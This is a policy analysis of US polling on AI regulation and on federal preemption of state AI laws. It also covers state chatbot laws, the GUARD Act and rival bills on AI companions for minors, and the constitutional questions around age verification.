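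Morning Consult asked again on 22–24 November for TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), and got 71% before the statements and 75% after them. The institute's poll, taken within days of this one, found 57% to 19% against preemption. The two results can both be true, since a national policy could set minimum rules and let states add stricter ones. TechNet never asked whether Congress should stop states from regulating, and 70% of its respondents agreed that national standards would be important and could still let states deal with their own residents' concerns.

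TechNet's summary also misstates the wording of its own question. It says that 68% think state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but the question was about "national security standards", which few people would expect a local government to write.

Still, TechNet found that most people don't want 50 separate sets of rules, which the institute's polls missed. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which has no stake in the dispute, supports this. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were not sure. Republicans favoured federal leadership by 47% to 15%.

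| Poll | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | Blocking state AI rules for ten years | 18% for, 55% against, 27% unsure |
| Institute for Family Studies, September 2025 | Preventing state AI laws or protecting children | 90% chose protecting children |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Blocking state AI rules through a defense bill | 19% for, 57% against, 24% unsure |
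| TechNet, November 2025 | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71% national, 29% state |
| Annenberg, early 2026 | Who should lead on regulation | 52% federal, 15% state, 33% unsure |

Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes preemption, notes that in Echelon's May 2025 poll 53% of likely voters trusted state and local leaders more than politicians in Congress to regulate AI appropriately. Echelon also found that 73% wanted both levels of government to regulate AI. A federal floor, which states could exceed, would fit nearly all these answers. A poll that asked voters to choose between a floor and a ceiling, with a sentence explaining each, would test this better than any of the questions above.

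Polls show much more clearly that the public wants more regulation of some kind. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone in March 2026, and 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% of all respondents and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little.

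### The January 2026 survey and its experiment

The institute's most ambitious poll surveyed almost 6,200 people. Most earlier polls were too small to compare states, so this one combined a national sample with larger samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) say they tried to word every question neutrally, and that some respondents complained the survey favoured the AI industry.

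About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and 62% thought states should be free to regulate AI in businesses and homes. Toscano and Stone described five situations and asked whether the AI company should face major fines or penalties in each. Seventy percent said yes if its AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, but 43% also said yes if it gave a student incorrect study help. It is hard to believe that so many people have considered heavy fines for bad homework advice and support them. Some of these answers probably express dislike of AI companies more than a view about liability law.

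The experiment asked whether a candidate's position on AI would change votes. Each respondent considered one candidate for their district in 2026, whom the researchers randomly made a Democrat or a Republican. They also randomly gave the candidate one of three positions:

- support for making AI companies liable for harm to children;
- support for limiting state regulation of AI;
- support for faster permits for power plants that serve AI data centres.

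Respondents said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Toscano and Stone then subtracted the "less likely" percentage from the "more likely" percentage.

Liability for harm to children was popular nearly everywhere. Supporting it helped candidates of both parties, especially with their own voters. Backing preemption hurt Republican candidates with both Republican and Democratic voters in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024. Republican voters in Michigan and Louisiana were especially willing to turn against such candidates.

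Other results were less favorable to the institute's position. Republicans nationally were close to neutral about candidates who supported preemption or faster permits. Republican candidates in blue and purple states did not lose support for backing preemption, and Republican voters in blue states preferred those who backed it. These results are hard to reconcile with Toscano and Stone's statement that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners for elected officials". Their report includes the blue-state result, but the institute's short version for the public, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, mentions only the red states.

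Random assignment makes this better evidence than asking people which issues matter to them, since respondents who saw different positions should otherwise be alike. But there were six combinations of party and position, so only about a thousand people saw each, and the groups are much smaller once respondents are also divided by their own party and type of state. The blue-state groups must be particularly small, because none of the six states with extra interviews is blue. Toscano and Stone also say they sorted the states into red, purple and blue after noticing that Republicans in their chosen states differed from Republicans elsewhere. Because they chose this grouping after seeing some of the results, both the red-state penalty and the blue-state reward need to be confirmed in a new sample.

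### Companions for children and parents' other worries

The same survey asked about AI companions for children, and the results were less lopsided than in September. In it, 48% thought it mostly or totally false that AI chatbots can be good friends for children, 8% thought it true, and the rest were unsure or did not know what AI companions were. In a separate question, 63% opposed children having AI friends, including 23% who would allow exceptions, so about 40% were opposed in every case. Another 30% thought AI companions acceptable as long as they did not replace human friends, and 7% saw them as a real answer to childhood loneliness.

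Toscano and Stone call this overwhelming support for blocking and restricting access. The result shows clear disapproval, but more than a third of voters would accept something that the institute wants to keep off the market entirely. Opposition was stronger in September because that poll's question was about sexual conversations with minors, while this one was about friendship. Lawmakers have almost everyone's support for banning those sexual conversations, but not for banning the friendships.

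Toscano and Stone also asked parents what worried them about their children's future:

| Worry | Share of parents |
|---|---|
| Health and wellness | 51% |
| Safety from crime | 50% |
| Quality of education | 47% |
| Mental health and happiness | 42% |
| How technology is changing childhood | 39% |
| AI's effect on their job prospects | 38% |
| Society's morals | 33% |

Technology thus ranks behind at least four older worries, and well behind the first two. Toscano and Stone reply that concern about AI has grown from nothing in about three years, and that the only answer option that mentioned AI was about jobs. A parent who fears that a chatbot will make a child depressed might have chosen mental health instead. This is a fair criticism of the question, but it also means the survey can't support their claim that AI is one of the top parenting concerns in America.

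### Safety tests and schools

By May 2026 the White House was considering mandatory safety tests for advanced AI models before their release. When the Institute for Family Studies polled 1,000 Americans on the idea for *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*, 82% supported it and 4% opposed it. Support was higher among Trump voters (90%) than Harris voters (79%), probably because the question presented the tests as a White House proposal. When YouGov asked about safety tests without mentioning the White House, the two groups were about equally supportive.

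Other polls also find support for AI regulation, but by smaller margins. The Miami Herald reported a June 2026 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter AI regulation, in which 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported a formal review of new models. The best evidence comes from the University of Maryland, where researchers gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the strongest arguments on both sides before asking their opinion. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that majorities found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation, but 79% still wanted a government test before companies could use AI for decisions in areas such as health care and hiring. The Institute for Family Studies has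 not used this method to ask about preemption, where it would be most useful.

In its latest survey, in July 2026, the institute asked 2,000 parents of school-age children about AI in schools. Hayden, Toscano and Burchfiel (2026), in *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1*, reported that 75% supported pausing the introduction of AI into schools and 25% opposed it, so no parents were recorded as unsure. The full report followed in November. According to Terry (2026), in *Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools*, it found that 56% wanted schools to block students' use of AI completely and another quarter wanted students to use it less.

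"Pause" can mean different things to different parents. Echelon surveyed 1,528 parents in September for the National Parents Union's *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026), and 71% supported banning students' use of AI chatbots during the school day. But 77% also wanted schools to teach children to use AI effectively, so at least 48% wanted both. In an earlier survey for the group, only one parent in eight said schools should stay away from AI altogether. The National Parents Union campaigns against bans, but its figures suggest that many parents who would support a pause still want their children to learn about AI at school.

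### From opinions to votes and laws

Toscano and Stone warn that politicians who champion the AI industry may lose elections over it, but they also say that readers should take respondents' reports about changing their votes "with a grain of salt". They are right to be cautious, because voters in the experiment considered one fact about a candidate, while voters in a real election know the candidate's party, have views on prices and immigration, and may never learn where the candidate stands on preemption. A quarter of voters had no opinion on preemption even when YouGov asked them directly, so it is unlikely to decide many general elections. It could matter more in a Republican primary, where party does not separate the candidates, but the experiment did not cover primaries. A stronger test would compare how similar Republicans who took opposite positions on preemption did in the 2026 midterms.

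Polls also can't show that a popular law would work. Nine in ten people agree that AI companies should act in their users' best interests, but a court couldn't use that result to decide whether a romantic chatbot is in a lonely adult's best interests, or whether a company should show a teenager's private conversations to a parent. People can sensibly want children protected without knowing whether age checks or lawsuits would protect them better.

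The institute has the stronger argument on the narrower question of what the public wants. Members of Congress who vote for a federal ceiling can say that most Americans want national rules, but they have no good evidence that most Americans want to forbid states from adding their own.

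## State AI laws, federal preemption and chatbot rules for minors

Republican leaders have tried several times since 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove it. House leaders then tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, but gave up in early December. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the White House published a framework of light national rules and asked Congress to enact it in place of state laws.

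Congress had not preempted state AI laws by early December 2026. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a draft that would preempt them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal move towards preemption since the executive order. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can preempt state laws without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast reported in late November in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but thinks a federal standard may follow.

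### What the institute would accept

The Institute for Family Studies does not oppose all preemption. In *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025), it said it had opposed efforts to block the states "without a federal standard in place". The post introduced a letter to Trump, dated 5 December 2025, in which the institute and its allies urged him not to sign the executive order and to work instead for a federal child-safety standard that "does not tie the hands of states from legislating on future threats". This request goes further than the post's phrase about a federal standard, which on its own would let Congress pass a weak standard and then forbid anything stricter.

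In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) explained the position more fully the following April. He accepted that "properly tailored" preemption could be useful and cited Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a draft she had not yet introduced, as a constructive example. Its preemption clause leaves states free to pass stronger protections for children and consumers. So the institute wants federal law to set only a minimum for those protections. It could presumably accept federal rules that states can't exceed on other subjects, such as how companies test their most advanced models.

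The letter lists 22 organisations, though the institute refers to several dozen in its introduction. They include conservative groups, such as the Center for Arizona Policy, Kansas Family Voice and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and groups that are not conservative, such as Common Sense Media, the lobbying arm of the American Psychological Association, and Encode AI, a youth-led group concerned with AI's wider dangers. The earlier campaign against the moratorium was even more mixed. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes the institute's warning that the moratorium would override state laws against pornographic deepfakes, alongside objections from the Teamsters union and the chief executive of Anthropic. These groups agree that states should keep their powers, but they may not agree on how states should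 use them.

### Counting the state laws

David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", said in March 2026 that fifty states were going in fifty directions, and cited 1,200 AI bills introduced that year. Hayden wrote his memo partly as a reply, and he points out that most bills never become law. In 2025 state legislatures enacted only 136 of 1,136 AI-related bills, and 26 of those directly regulated AI companies, according to the tracking service MultiState.ai. At the same rate, the 1,200 bills Sacks cited would produce about 27 laws that directly regulate AI companies.

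For his own count, Hayden gathered 276 laws enacted between 2023 and 2025 that deal with AI in some way, mostly from the databases of MultiState.ai and the National Conference of State Legislatures. He left out laws on self-driving vehicles. He found that 33 of the 276, or 12%, placed specific rules on developers, who build AI systems, or deployers, who use them, and that only 12 states had passed such laws. The full set covers a wide range of subjects:

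| Subject | States | Laws |
|---|---|---|
| Government use, committees and task forces | 34 | 85 |
| Deepfakes | 38 | 82 |
| Consumer protection, including chatbots | 28 | 69 |
| Education | 30 | 46 |
| State budgets | 28 | 43 |
| Health care | 17 | 25 |
| Economic development | 14 | 20 |
| Contracts, personal likeness and legal personhood | 8 | 17 |

Many laws appear under more than one subject, so the rows add up to far more than 276.

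This is a good answer to Sacks's number, but the 12% figure means less than it seems to because the 276 laws include money for wildfire forecasting in Hawaii and a tax credit for investors in Indiana. A hundred more laws like these would lower the percentage without changing any company's legal costs. The figure of 33 is also uncertain. Hayden does not list those laws or explain how he chose them, and his own descriptions mention laws binding private companies in at least 13 states.

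Hayden also argues that the laws express a consensus, and the ten chatbot laws he found in eight states are a fair test of this. California requires companion chatbots to remind users during long sessions that they are not human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New Hampshire makes operators liable if a chatbot encourages a child towards sexual conduct, drugs, self-harm or violence. Texas forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm or crime, and Illinois reserves therapy for licensed professionals. A company could obey all of these rules at once, so the states do seem to be heading in roughly the same direction.

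States differ on who enforces the rules, though. Californians harmed by a companion chatbot can sue, while New Hampshire relies on its attorney general. Hayden concludes from the statutes that "Americans want accountability", which goes further than his evidence. He concedes that lobbying shapes what legislatures pass, and some of the 276 laws he cites favour the industry. For example, West Virginia exempted certain data centres from local zoning rules, and Montana limited government's power to restrict computing.

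A larger problem is that one big state can set the rules for the whole country. A company may find it cheaper to follow California's law everywhere than to build a separate version of its product for Californians. California, Texas and New York all regulate AI companies, and more than a quarter of Americans live in those three states. New York's RAISE Act forbids developers to release an advanced model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer would be unlikely to launch such a model in the other 49 states and skip New York, so the number of other states with similar laws makes little difference to that developer.

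Hayden's count therefore understates the burden. But a company that follows the strictest state's laws everywhere has one set of rules to obey, which is not the chaos that Sacks described. Laws that contradict each other would cause the most trouble. Hayden shows that the laws are few, but he did not look for contradictions or estimate the cost of compliance.

His count also stops in December 2025. By August 2026 state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to Ambrose, who warns of a patchwork that would complicate compliance and still fail to protect children. In June New York's legislature passed a ban on companion chatbots for anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation (Tech Times, *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids*, 2026). McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are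 helping to draft state rules while seeking exemptions for some of their key products, which is a reason to read the bills' definitions closely before expecting the states to stand up to the industry.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption object to the reach of state AI laws as well as their number. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that a state that regulates how companies develop AI models is in effect governing people in other states, who have no vote there. He would let states regulate how people use AI within their borders and leave the rules on development to Congress. Courts offer companies only limited help against laws that affect other states, so a company that dislikes another state's rules mostly has to take its complaint to Congress. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from closely confined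 pigs, even though nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from elsewhere.

The White House also argues that a patchwork of state laws endangers innovation and national security, and a coalition led by Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, backs preemption. Google can more easily afford lawyers to track a dozen state codes than a start-up can, and a delay in developing advanced models might help China. Even Hayden's memo contains some support for preemption. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed the broadest state law on AI discrimination in 2024 but immediately asked legislators to rework it and said he would prefer a federal framework. Legislators failed to rework the law in a special session in 2025 and postponed enforcement to June 2026.

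These are good reasons for national rules on how companies train and test advanced models, but poor reasons to stop a state from keeping romantic chatbots away from children. A company can switch off romantic role-play for minors without retraining its model, and it is hard to see how restricting American children's access to it would help China. The White House partly conceded this in the executive order, which told officials to leave state child-safety laws out of the preemption they would propose to Congress but did not also exempt those laws from the Justice Department's lawsuits.

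### The GUARD Act and its rivals

The institute has praised the GUARD Act more warmly than any other federal rule. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote the bill. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Emerging AI Policy Consensus* (2026) calls it "the best of American federalism" because it builds on state laws and corrects their weaknesses. Hawley defends the bill in terms that Toscano might have used. He told colleagues that whether AI strengthens families is "a choice, not an inevitability", according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*.

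The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) contains Hawley's revised text. It defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user in one of two ways. Either it shows lasting affection or engages with the user's emotional disclosures, or it keeps up a persistent persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. A company that offered one would have to:

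- require every user to have an account, and freeze existing accounts until their owners proved they were adults;
- check age with something better than a typed birth date, such as an identity document, a bank record or a verified app-store account;
- repeat the check from time to time;
- keep out anyone it found to be under 18.

Companies would face civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. There would also be a criminal fine of up to $250,000 for offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or urges them towards suicide or violence. All chatbots, not only companions, would have to tell users at the start of each conversation that they are not human.

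The bill sets a floor, as the institute wants, because state laws that are at least as protective would stay in force. But it leaves out other parts of the institute's programme: it does not give families a right to sue, create a duty of loyalty, or stop adults from using romantic AI companions.

The definition does not resolve the problem Virginia's legislative staff raised about general assistants. ChatGPT may well be simulating an emotional interaction if it comforts a 15-year-old about a breakup night after night. If the bill covers ChatGPT, tens of millions of adults may have to prove their age to keep using it. Otherwise, the bill's ban would not apply to the product in the Raine case, although its criminal provisions might.

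The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026) records that the bill reached the full Senate on 11 May, with cosponsors ranging from Republican Tom Cotton to Democrat Chris Murphy.

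Several rival bills rely more on parents. On 29 June the House voted 267 to 117 to pass the KIDS Act, an online safety package that includes a requirement for parental controls on chatbots. A late compromise changed its preemption clause so that the bill would set a minimum standard that states could exceed, rather than a maximum, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own package, which would have AI companies offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots, according to Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*. The two chambers disagree mainly about social media, where senators want companies to have a legal duty of reasonable care.

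Other senators have proposed narrower measures. A bill from John Curtis and Adam Schiff sets out a framework for child safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Another, from Andy Kim and Jon Husted, would require parental safeguards and forbid chatbots to encourage self-harm or have romantic interactions with children, as News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported in July. Any of these bills not enacted before the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

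### Privacy and parents' choice

Critics often treat these bills alike, although their objections do not apply equally to all of them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, accepts that Hawley's revision fixed part of the original GUARD Act, which could have covered nearly every chatbot and even search engines. It still objects to the age checks because millions of Americans lack current identity documents or accounts at major banks, and others may give up a lawful service rather than hand over such records.

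This is a serious drawback, mostly for adults. People tell AI companions things they would not want anyone to link to their driving licence. The bill would limit how much age data companies collect and forbid them to share or sell it, which would reduce the risk of a leak but not eliminate it. It would also allow any other "commercially reasonable" method of checking age. That might include estimating age from a face scan, which needs no identity document but raises its own privacy problems.

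EFF is less convincing when it warns that the bill might cover an empathetic customer service chatbot. The bill excludes chatbots that can't discuss anything outside a narrow purpose, which describes most customer service chatbots. EFF's fear that a $250,000 penalty will lead small developers to shut out all minors is more plausible, because the bill gives them little reason to risk offering minors a borderline product.

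EFF's objection about parents should trouble the institute most. The GUARD Act contains no exception for parental consent. EFF gives the examples of a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child, and a family that thinks a chatbot would help an isolated teenager practise conversation. A parent could open an account and hand over the phone, but could not openly give permission. The institute's 2022 measures on social media mostly let parents decide, whereas this bill does not.

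Supporters can answer that parents have little authority over an app they do not know their child is using, and that an age check at least stops children from signing up alone. That is a good argument for requiring a parent's permission, which would stop them just as well, but not for overruling a parent who has thought about it and said yes. The law should overrule such a parent on sexual role-play, as it does when a parent approves of a child's use in pornography. But for storytelling characters, the bills built on parental controls fit the institute's principles better than the one it has endorsed.

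Those bills have critics too. Joe Mullin of EFF criticizes a separate proposal in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026). In a post that Roll Call quotes, he also argues that the KIDS Act would push services towards checking age without explicitly requiring it, since a service that must protect users it knows to be minors will want to identify them. Ambrose criticizes chatbot bills in general, objecting that bans would cut children off from useful tools along with harmful ones.

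### How far the pornography ruling reaches

Supporters of age limits often cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that the state could keep such material from children, who have no constitutional right to see it, and that checking adults' ages burdened adults' rights only incidentally. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must advance an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The three dissenters wanted strict scrutiny, which is much harder for a law to survive.

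The ruling gives good support to the parts of the GUARD Act that concern sexual conversations with minors, but much less to a ban on affectionate ones. A chatbot that says it missed a teenager, or plays a loyal knight in an adventure story, may be bad for that teenager, but its words are not obscene by any standard. In 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors because the state had no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. A judge might well treat a fictional companion similarly. After *Paxton*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a Mississippi law requiring age checks on social media was probably unconstitutional, even though the Court let the state enforce it while the case continued.

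The government's best reply is that a chatbot is a product and its output is not protected speech. The judge in the Garcia case declined, at that early stage, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech, and higher courts have not settled the question. But the GUARD Act identifies companions partly by whether their responses suggest affection, which makes it harder to argue that the law is unrelated to what they say. If a court struck down the ban on companions, the bill's severability clause would keep the rest in force, including the penalties for sexual conversations with children.
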